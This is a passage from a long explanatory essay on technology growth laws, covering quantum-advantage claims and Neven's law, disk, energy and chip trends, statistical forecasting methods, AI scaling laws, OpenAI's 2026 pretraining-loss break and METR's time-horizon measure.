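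They did it partly by exploiting Sycamore's errors. Since the chip's output was only 0.2% faithful, the simulation didn't have to be more accurate than that. The researchers cut eight links in the network. Each cut halved the fidelity, leaving it at about 1/256, or 0.4%, but together the cuts greatly reduced the computation needed. In June 2024 a larger team used 1,432 GPUs to produce three million samples in 86.4 seconds (*Leapfrogging Sycamore*, 2024). That is three times as many samples as Sycamore produced, in less than half the time, though the GPUs used about three times as much energy.

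Google had reached much the same conclusion by then. Its 2023 paper estimated that Frontier could do the 2019 task in about six seconds. The estimated time had fallen from 10,000 years, a factor of about 50 billion, in three and a half years. Faster hardware accounts for only a small part of that gain. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023) puts the gain from algorithms alone at a factor of about 10 billion.

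Other claims have shrunk as well. A team at the University of Science and Technology of China ran 56 qubits on its Zuchongzhi chip, and *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) estimated that the most powerful supercomputer would need at least eight years to match it. Three months later, the team's *Quantum Computational Advantage via 60-Qubit 24-Cycle Random Circuit Sampling* (2021) estimated that the Summit supercomputer would need 48,000 years to match a 60-qubit run. The team's newest chip has 105 qubits, and *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage* (2024) estimates that the Frontier supercomputer would need 6.4 billion years for a task that used 83 of them.

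| Experiment | Qubits, cycles | First estimate | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore, 2019 | 53, 20 | 10,000 years | 86 seconds (done, 2024) |
| Zuchongzhi, June 2021 | 56, 20 | At least 8 years | 20 minutes per million samples (Google's estimate, 2023) |
| Zuchongzhi, September 2021 | 60, 24 | 48,000 years | 40 days per million samples (Google's estimate, 2023) |
| Sycamore, 2023 | 67, 32 | 12 years to 10^13 years | Nobody had simulated it by late 2024 |
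| Zuchongzhi 3.0, 2024 | 83, 32 | 6.4 billion years | – |
| Willow, 2024 | 103, 40 | 10^25 years | – |

The 40-day figure somewhat understates the ordinary computer's disadvantage, because it covers only one million samples. The 60-qubit chip had produced 70 million, which would take the ordinary computer nearly eight years at that rate.

LaRose lists eleven claims of quantum advantage from 2019 to early 2024, some of them for other tasks and other kinds of machine. Researchers had fully refuted two by doing the job faster on ordinary computers. For four more, they had found algorithms that should do the job on a supercomputer of the near future. One of these four was a Chinese experiment with light, even though a supercomputer was estimated to need more than 600 million years to match it. Researchers had seriously challenged another two claims, and the remaining three still stood.

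The second premise of Neven's law has nevertheless held up better than the individual claims. Every known general simulation method still needs exponentially more computation as circuits grow, and faster hardware alone can't change that. If ordinary computers double in speed every two years, they gain the equivalent of one qubit in that time. Better algorithms can help them more than faster hardware, because they can remove many doublings at once. The 50-billion-fold gain on the 2019 task amounts to about 35 doublings, enough to offset 35 extra qubits if each doubled the computation. Over the same period, Google added 14 qubits and twelve cycles.

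The formula for Neven's law doesn't show either kind of progress, and the law's two versions treat that progress differently. Aaronson's version refers to the difficulty of simulation on a fixed classical computer, so it leaves out hardware progress. Neven's compares quantum computers with ordinary ones as they improve. Andrew Childs of the University of Maryland told Quanta Magazine that, with so much changing on both sides, he found it hard to call the growth doubly exponential.

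The second premise also holds only if the chip's errors per cycle stay below a threshold, which Google's 2023 paper measured. Above it, the qubits behave like several smaller groups instead of one large system, and an ordinary computer can simulate each group separately. Even for Sycamore's 2019 circuits, a single GPU that simulated two halves independently reached 12% of the chip's score in about a second. Google put the threshold at no less than 0.47 errors per cycle across the whole chip, and its 67-qubit test was safely below that. At the same error rate per qubit, though, a chip of around 150 qubits would reach the threshold. The computation needed for simulation therefore keeps growing exponentially only while engineers cut errors about as fast as they add qubits.

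Two months before Google's announcement, Gil Kalai, a mathematician and long-standing sceptic, published *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019). He argued that chips would never become good enough for quantum supremacy and that Neven's law "does not reflect reality". The 67-qubit and 103-qubit tests are strong evidence against the first claim. But Kalai also held that gates a hundred times better than the best of 2019 are beyond reach, and a 3.5-fold improvement is too small to test that.

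### Neven's evidence for his law

Neven has since cited the growing estimates as evidence for his law. In a talk transcribed in *The power of quantum computers grows at a double exponential rate*, he said that Frontier would need a billion years for a newer run of the experiment, up from an earlier estimate of 10,000 years. In *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip*, Google's announcement of the chip, he gave an estimate of 10^25 years for a task that took Willow five minutes. He expected ordinary computers to keep improving on the task, as they had after 2019, but wrote that the widening gap showed quantum processors "peeling away at a double exponential rate".

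The gap is real, and later improvements are unlikely to close it soon. If better algorithms cut Willow's figure by a factor of 50 billion, as they did Sycamore's, it would still be 200 trillion years. Neven's evidence for the shape of the growth is much weaker than the evidence for the gap.

Doubly exponential growth means that the number of orders of magnitude gained per year keeps rising, and the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it does. For the 67-qubit test, Google estimated that Frontier would need 10^13 years if each GPU worked separately with its own memory, 10,000 years if the machine could pool all its memory, and 12 years if it could also use its disks with no loss of speed. Memory assumptions alone change the answer by a factor of about 10^12. The 10^25 years for Willow is larger than the highest of these figures by the same factor, so a year and a half of progress is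 no bigger than the uncertainty in the 67-qubit estimate.

Estimates from different years are also hard to compare because researchers have had five years to try to lower the 2019 figure and much less time to work on the newest one. Using the revised estimate of six seconds for the old task doesn't fix this. It makes the growth look even steeper, but it also means that the lead Neven was measuring in 2019 would not have existed against the algorithms of 2023.

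The early pace did not last. Going from a laptop to a million processors in two months is a gain of roughly 2^20. Even without accelerating, that pace would have multiplied the computing needed for simulation by 2^120 a year. Google's estimates of the simulation time rose from 10,000 years in 2019 to 10^25 years in 2024, a factor of about 2^14 a year. The early gains probably came from engineers getting a new chip to work properly, which they could do only once.

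### Whether the law could fail

Neven gave no doubling time, so no later chip can fall behind schedule. He also didn't say which task the advantage refers to, and its size depends heavily on the task. On random circuit sampling it is enormous. But when Google announced Willow, it said ordinary computers could still do all the scientifically interesting simulations its chips had done. Google also builds the chips, picks the test and publishes most of the estimates of how long ordinary computers would take.

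Testing a growth law requires knowing what quantity grows, how fast, from what date and who measures it. Neven's law clearly specifies only the starting date, May 2019, when Neven announced it. The law is therefore untestable as he stated it, though not necessarily false. Two stricter readings can be checked. If the law means that Google's qubit count grows exponentially at anything like the pace of early 2019, it has failed. If it means that the size of program a chip can run doubles every few years, it has held so far, but on only three data points. The faster-than-exponential curves some researchers fit to AI data also rest on few data points.

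Forecasts about quantum computers can be more specific than this. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2022) fitted exponential curves to the number of qubits and the quality of gates across the field. Assuming that both trends would continue, it gave less than a 5% chance that anyone would demonstrate a first error-corrected computation on superconducting chips before 2026, and less than a 5% chance that a quantum computer could break 2048-bit RSA, a widely used form of encryption, before 2039. The assumption may turn out to be wrong, but either event happening before its date would count against the forecast.

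## The four laws side by side and the wider record of technology forecasts

Of the four laws proposed as equals or successors to Moore's law, only Huang's has held at a claimed rate, and only in its weaker version.

| Law and year of naming | Quantity | Claimed rate | Record when named | Later rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kryder's, 2005 | Bits per square inch of disk | Kryder used 40% a year, a doubling about every 2 years | 49 years | Doubling every 8.5 years, 2012–2025 | Held for about five years, then slowed |
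| Koomey's, 2011 | Computations per kilowatt-hour | Doubling every 1.57 years | 63 years | Doubling every 2.6 years since 2000 | Slowed before it had a name |
| Huang's, 2018 | Speed of graphics chips on AI work | More than doubling every 2 years; in Nvidia's version, about every year | 5 years | At 16 bits, doubling every 1.4 years on Nvidia's data-centre chips and every 2.3 years across all makers | Held on Nvidia's chips in the 2-year version; redefined in Nvidia's own |
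| Neven's, 2019 | Lead of quantum computers over ordinary ones | Doubly exponential, with no rate | 5 months | No agreed measure | Untestable |

The two laws that slowed are the two with half a century of data, so a long record did not keep a law from slowing. Huang's law has done better with only five years of data, but the later rates in its row include years before 2018, so they are not a clean out-of-sample test.

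### Which trends get names

These four cases may overstate how often growth laws fail, because people tend to name a trend when its growth is most impressive. Kryder's law got its name just after disk density had been growing by more than 100% a year, and Neven's after a single winter of rapid progress at Google.

An unusually fast stretch is usually part real and part luck, so the next stretch tends to be slower even if the underlying rate has not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) report that the cost of hard disk storage fell by an average of 0.58 a year in natural logarithms, or 44%, with a standard deviation of 0.32 from year to year. The average over five years then has a standard deviation of 0.32/√5, or about 0.14. Five years that were one standard deviation faster than average would therefore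 show costs falling 51% a year, and anyone who based a law on them would have set the rate too high.

Koomey's law instead took its rate from a line fitted to six decades of data, so its problem was an unnoticed slowdown rather than a short run of unusually fast progress.

Steady trends rarely get names, so looking only at named laws makes trends seem less reliable than they are. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of milk in the United States fell about 2% a year for 79 years, with a yearly scatter of only 2%. Magnetic tape has no famous law either, though it was the only storage medium whose industry roadmap matched its record.

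Growth laws also look more reliable when the sample omits technologies that haven't improved, and it does, because people fit exponential curves only to technologies that were already improving. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago. Oil companies have captured and stored carbon dioxide commercially for 50 years without making it any cheaper, and nuclear power has become more expensive.

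Predicting which technologies will start to improve is even harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that MIT's Technology Review did poorly at predicting breakthrough technologies, and suggested watching for rapid, sustained improvement in components instead.

### Sixty-two technologies

A fairer test applies the same method to many technologies, famous or not. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to data from before some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. This tests the formula out of sample without having to wait for new data.

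They compared six formulas. The simplest is a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost y of one unit falls by a fixed percentage each year:

y = B · e^(−mt).

Here t is time, and B and m are constants. The main alternative goes back to Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aircraft in 1936. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts that he found costs falling as a power of the number built, and that he followed fixed designs, so he was measuring better manufacturing and not better aeroplanes. Later researchers applied the formula to whole technologies. In Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production x, the total number of units ever made:

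y = B · x^(−w).

Every doubling of x then cuts the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−w).

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecasts if cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = A · e^(gt). Moore's law says costs fall over time regardless of how much is produced, while Wright's law says they fall because people make more. Solving the production equation for t and substituting the result into Moore's formula gives Wright's formula, with w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured w was close to m/g.

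Solar power is an example. Way and colleagues report costs falling about 10% a year while output grew 44% a year, so

w ≈ 0.105/0.365 ≈ 0.29,

and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 18%. While output keeps growing at that pace, nobody can tell the two laws apart from cost data. If output growth slowed to 10% a year, Moore's law would still have costs falling 10% a year, but Wright's would have them falling less than 3%.

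Wright's law gave the best hindcasts, with Moore's close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later confirmed that Wright's advantage was slight and that the two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction by similar amounts. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Adding variables to the formulas did not improve the forecasts. One formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Another with an extra variable did worse than Wright's law at long range. With 20 or 30 data points, each added constant makes it easier for a formula to fit random variation.

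The size of the errors matters more than the ranking. If E is the error in the base-10 logarithm of cost, a typical hindcast h years ahead had

√|E| ≈ 0.17 + 0.025h.

The paper describes this as growth of 2.5% a year, which makes it sound slower than it is, because that figure applies to the square root of a logarithm. Converted back to costs, the typical error is about 9% after one year, 22% after five, a factor of 1.5 after ten and a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

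Forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so knowing how erratic a technology is matters more than choosing the right formula. Forecasts for beer, sugar and aluminium were much better than average, mostly because their costs changed slowly.

These results are about the cost of a single kind of product. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the same formulas to the technological knowledge of 66 developing and emerging economies and got conflicting results. One formula gave a doubling time of about five years, while in another, slow learning delayed doubling by 18 years.

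### How the error band grows

A typical error says little about how wrong one particular forecast might be. Farmer and Lafond derived a range for each forecast. They modelled technological progress as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher cost. A forecast from a fitted trend line would instead return to the line.

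The forecast for τ years ahead takes the latest value and adds τ times the average change over the past m years. It can miss because new shocks arrive and because the past average differs from the true drift. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is

K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m).

The term τ comes from new shocks, which add K² to the variance each year. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift. The forecaster repeats that error every year, so this term grows with the square of the horizon, though it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, and the drift error dominates at longer horizons. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for the forecaster having to estimate K too. It equals 2 for a five-year record and 1.07 for a 33-year record.

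Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each using only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. Good years tend to follow good years, so shocks don't cancel as quickly as independent ones would. They therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next, which changes the variance to

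K²/(1 + θ²) · [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)].

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon, but that value was chosen to produce the match. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave about 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. So the prediction of how the error band widens with the horizon passed a real test, but the band's overall width was partly fitted.

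Their own example is solar modules, the panels that turn light into electricity. The price was $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, the drift was −0.10, K was 0.15 and the record had 33 yearly changes. Putting these numbers into the formula, and taking two standard deviations either side as the 95% range, gives:

| Year | Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | $0.74 | $0.55–$1.01 |
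| 2018 | 5 | $0.50 | $0.19–$1.28 |
| 2023 | 10 | $0.30 | $0.07–$1.29 |
| 2030 | 17 | $0.15 | $0.02–$1.18 |

The central forecast falls steadily, but the upper end of the range hardly moves after the first few years. Although solar module prices had fallen steadily for 33 years, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, give a typical module cost for 2023 of $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. By this rough check, the central forecast of $0.30 was a bit more than a quarter too high, but well within the range.

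The formula would have done badly on hard disks. Applying Farmer and Lafond's figures for disk cost, which come from 20 years of data, to the 2012 price of about $100 per terabyte would have given a forecast of about five cents in 2025, with a 95% range reaching up to about $3. The actual average price was about $15. The formula allows for random shocks around a constant rate, but disks had run into a physical limit that changed the rate.

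Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. This probably makes the method look better than it is. A forecaster at the time could not have known the whole record, and the 13 may include technologies that improved for a while and then stalled, which are the cases in which a trend fails. On the other hand, better data would probably give smaller errors, because some series mix prices with costs or, as with television sets, ignore big gains in quality.

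### Solar power, flash memory and DNA sequencing

Solar power is the best-known case where extending a simple trend would have given a better forecast than the experts did. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how quickly the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection compounds to a 23% fall, and the actual rate to 80%. Extending the older trend of 10% a year would have predicted a 65% fall, which was still too small but much closer.

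The modellers had a reason to be cautious. Their models calculated the cheapest energy system on the assumption that the future was fully known, and under Wright's law the result would have had solar plants being built implausibly fast to bring the cost down. The modellers therefore limited construction and set minimum costs for solar power, but actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums. Way and colleagues concede that these projections were not meant as forecasts, though policymakers used them to plan.

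Forecasts of solar installations have repeatedly been too low. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the annual World Energy Outlook kept projecting that installations would level off while they kept growing, and how United Nations projections kept showing falling birth rates leveling off too soon. According to pv magazine, a solar trade publication, the research firm BloombergNEF got the trajectory roughly right, but its first-quarter forecasts have averaged about 10% below actual installations since 2011. The magazine also covered a comparison of 40 studies, a few of which tracked the fall in solar prices from 2020 to 2022 but none of which predicted the plunge that followed.

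Expert forecasts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. This may be partly because the industry gains from promising cheap power, but shared assumptions can also push a whole field's forecasts too high or too low.

The best-known forecast for flash memory, by contrast, was far too optimistic. Hwang Chang-gyu, who ran Samsung's memory business, predicted in 2002 that the capacity of flash chips would double every year, and the press called this Hwang's law. Samsung announced a chip of twice the capacity each year until 2007 but missed the next step in 2008. By IBM's figures, flash density grew about 33-fold from 2012 to 2025, while doubling every year would have given more than 8,000-fold. Still, the people who expected flash to hit its technical limits before 2020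 were too pessimistic.

The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen both faster and more slowly than forecasters expected. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, it fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $7 million in 2007, or 35% a year. Then laboratories adopted machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and the cost fell to about $340,000 in 2008 and about $5,000 in 2013. Extending the 2001–2007 trend would have given a 2013 forecast of more than $500,000, a hundred times the actual cost.

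A new forecast made in 2013 would have missed by as much in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond put the drift from 2001 to 2013 at −0.84, a fall of 57% a year. Extending that to 2022 gives a genome for about $3, but the actual cost was about $500. That was still within the 95% range, but the yearly scatter in the sequencing data (K = 0.83) was so large that the range extended several thousandfold in each direction. It would have included almost any outcome, so it was useless for planning.

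Trends can also slow and then partly recover. Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, found that the price of computing had been taking about 12 years to fall tenfold, after a couple of decades in which it took about four. The halving time had lengthened from 1.2 years to 3.6. Epoch AI later estimated that performance per dollar for AI chips doubles every 1.7 to 2.6 years, which falls in between. The measures differ too much to say how much of this recovery is real. Grace treated her own result as tentative because, she warned, the data were messy enough to hide several years of progress.

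### Tests since 2022

Researchers have since tested these methods further, mostly on energy. Way and colleagues ran hindcasts using Wright's law with error bands for solar power, wind, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For the first three, most later costs fell within the 95% bands. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate, but their bands were already wide because the record was short and erratic. The hindcasts had an advantage over real forecasts because they used the production that actually followed. A real forecaster would also have to predict production, which is harder to predict than cost.

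More flexible methods have done worse. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (2024), Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues examined several recent models, including some based on S-curves, and traced unreliable conclusions to overfitting, selective use of data and ad hoc assumptions.

In the Oxford thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that the usual way of fitting S-curves tends to estimate too low a ceiling, even when the data already cover 30% of the curve. That would produce the same error as in the solar projections, forecasting that growth is about to level off when it isn't. Wagenvoort then built a method from 120 historical cases of technologies spreading, and outcomes fell inside its forecast ranges about as often as they should. Its central forecast for solar output in 2050 is about 80 trillion kilowatt-hours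 a year, with a 90% range from 13 to 470 trillion. The historical cases all had to cover a complete S-curve, so they exclude technologies that faded early.

In November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind and solar power into parts and forecast each one, instead of extending the trend in the total. For solar, the cost of modules and the other costs of building a plant, such as installation and permits, have both fallen about 12% a year. For wind, turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades. They think this is because turbines became cheaper per unit of power partly by growing larger, which makes them harder to install.

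If these trends continue, cheaper turbines will matter less and less, and wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast $43 for wind and $8 for solar in 2050. In 2022, Farmer and his co-authors had written that they knew of no evidence for cost floors. They were objecting to floors that modellers had assumed, whereas this floor follows from a component that has not improved.

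Their solar forecast still depends on the unsettled choice between Moore's and Wright's laws. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, slower growth also means costs fall more slowly, and solar power would cost $12 to $15 in 2050 instead of $8. They treat the choice as open, citing research on the Second World War, when demand surged for reasons unrelated to cost. The research found that higher demand did lower prices, but that a plain exponential trend predicted them about as well.

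### What a forecaster may infer

For a technology with a long, steady record, extending the trend a few years is hard to beat. Nagy and colleagues' typical error of 22% after five years is small compared with most changes forecasters care about, and Kryder's four-year forecasts also came true. Starting from the latest value and using the longest available record both help. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the record to 16 years. Fewer than a third of their series were long enough to use beyond that point.

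Fast-improving technologies are less predictable. Farmer and Lafond found that the scatter K rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, although DNA sequencing, the most extreme case, probably strongly influences that result. For transistors, memory chips and hard disks, K was between 0.24 and 0.38.

Suppose some quantity has doubled every year for ten years, with K = 0.3. The formula's central forecast for three years ahead is an eightfold gain, with a 95% range from about 1.8-fold to 35-fold. For ten years ahead, it is a thousandfold gain, with a 95% range from about 30-fold to 36,000-fold, or about five to fifteen doublings.

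The range is roughly symmetrical in doublings, and the evidence mostly supports that. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast, though they had less data to judge by. A law that has just become famous probably got its name during a period of unusually fast growth, so it makes sense to expect somewhat slower growth than the claimed rate. There is less reason to expect growth to stop soon just because it has lasted a long time. The solar modellers expected that for years, and their forecasts were less accurate than extrapolating the trend.

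## The curves fitted to AI progress and how they have held

Researchers fit three kinds of curve to AI progress, and people often confuse them. A scaling law relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters and the computing power (compute) and data used to train it, without reference to dates. An input trend shows how much developers put in, such as compute or money, over time. A capability trend shows what models can do over time, measured by test scores or the length of task they can complete. It combines the effects of the other two with those of new methods, so the curve alone can't show why it bends.

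### More compute, less error

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score the result. They look up the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average over all n tokens:

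L = −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ.

This is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss fell as a power of the compute C:

L = k · C^(−0.05).

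Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The returns diminish steeply but regularly, so a developer could train small models and estimate how well a much larger one would do before paying to train it.

Kaplan's team also concluded that extra compute should go more toward a larger model than toward more text. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, but only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, just over one per parameter.

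Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and text should grow equally, each by a factor of 3.2 for ten times the compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and almost five times its text. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and did better on most tests. The 2020 curve fitted its own data well but was a poor guide to larger models, partly because of how Kaplan's team had trained theirs. Developers reduce the size of a model's adjustments as training proceeds, and the team had not matched that schedule to the length of each run.

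Hoffmann's formula also has a floor:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and A and B are constants. E, which they estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. At Chinchilla's size the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Ten times the compute would lower that to 1.87, a cut of less than 4% instead of 11%. The floor, like the ceiling of an S-curve, is hard to estimate from data far from it. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024, they put it at 1.82, which leaves about a third less room for improvement.

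Developers have since abandoned the 2022 proportions too, because a small model costs less to run, and the savings can justify training it on far more data than the formula recommends. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model of 2024 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

The general form of the scaling law seems intact. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can still forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But outsiders can't easily check this for the largest models, because the leading companies no longer publish their compute. OpenAI's latest loss plot has dates on the horizontal axis. Raschka takes it as evidence that pretraining has not hit a plateau, and he asked for the same plot with training compute on that axis, which would test the scaling law.

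### Compute by date

*AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, reported the best-known input trend. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. Over five years, the 2018 rate gives about a 200,000-fold increase, and Epoch AI's gives 1,000-fold to 3,000-fold. Like Kryder's law, the 2018 rate came from an unusually fast period, and it was based on only about five years of data.

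Better chips explain little of the growth in training compute. The computing speed that a dollar buys has been rising by roughly 30% to 50% a year, so bigger budgets and longer training runs must account for a roughly threefold increase every year. It is uncertain whether money, power and chip supplies can sustain that increase.

Combining an input trend with a scaling law gives a forecast of loss by date. If compute grows exponentially at rate g and the loss above the floor falls as C^(−α), then

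L(t) = E + b · e^(−αgt),

where b is the distance from the floor at the start. That distance shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly improvement gets smaller. With unchanged methods and steady growth in compute, loss should flatten out. OpenAI's loss did the opposite in 2026.

### OpenAI's record of its own loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 of 2022, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own software (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He published them because he wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

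Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

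There is clearly a break, but its size is uncertain because two joined lines with a free break date need four constants, and there are only about a dozen points. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, puts the speed-up at between fourfold and tenfold, depending on the fitting method. The dates also hide differences in model size. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed over the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while GPT-4.5, an unusually large model of early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5 of 2026. OpenAI could therefore have had a lower loss a year earlier by paying for it, and part of the flat stretch reflects a choice to sell smaller models.

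One explanation for the break is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 seems to have followed five or six months later, which left time for another increase in scale, since outsiders think the largest training runs take three to four months. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used chips it already had. That would be a one-off gain, and loss should soon fall more slowly again.

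Another explanation is that OpenAI found better training methods and is still finding them. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. The two explanations overlap on most of the facts, since a backlog of research also consists of new methods. They differ on whether the fast rate will last, and less than a year of data is too little to tell.

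The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Recent models train on more code, so a test on code may overstate their improvement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, newer models would look worse than they are. That could make the curve look too flat before the break, but it couldn't have caused the fall in loss in 2026. The worry about code looks weaker after Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and other material and found that the results hardly depended on the type of text.

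Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published on December 4, 2026, support the catch-up account. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One possible reason, according to METR, is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic would then have had less to catch up on. The two curves come from different test data, so only their shapes are comparable.

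### What loss leaves out

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems, and it learns to reason at length before it answers. Lorica gives the clearest example of how much this stage adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one number.

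Ivanov tried to separate the progress due to lower loss from the rest. He fitted the ECI scores of his 19 models as a linear function of loss and release date, and the fit accounted for 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models of the time were gaining 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress came from something other than lower loss, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. These are open models, and he doubts that the split carries over directly to the leading companies.

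A sevenfold speed-up in the decline of loss should still have left some trace in capability indexes. METR's researchers found no matching break in ECI or in their own index. In a December 5 note described by Techkoll, they suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so scores can rise while loss stays flat. OpenAI's models may have relied on long reasoning before 2026 and on better pretraining since. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, but it fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3.

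### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known capability trend uses task length instead of a score. METR introduced it in March 2025, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The method has four steps, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes:

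1. Collect software tasks, from ones that take seconds to ones that take many hours.
2. Pay skilled people to do them, and record how long they take.
3. Run each model about eight times on each task.
4. Fit a curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time.

The curve has two constants. One is the horizon h, and the other, β, sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. In the formula that METR (2026) gives, the horizon for any success rate p is

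h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At p = 50% this is h, and at 80% it is h · (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a three-hour horizon at 80%. With β = 0.6, its 80% horizon would be just over an hour. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the headline uses the 50% horizon, the more flattering of the two, and that the tasks are unlike real work.

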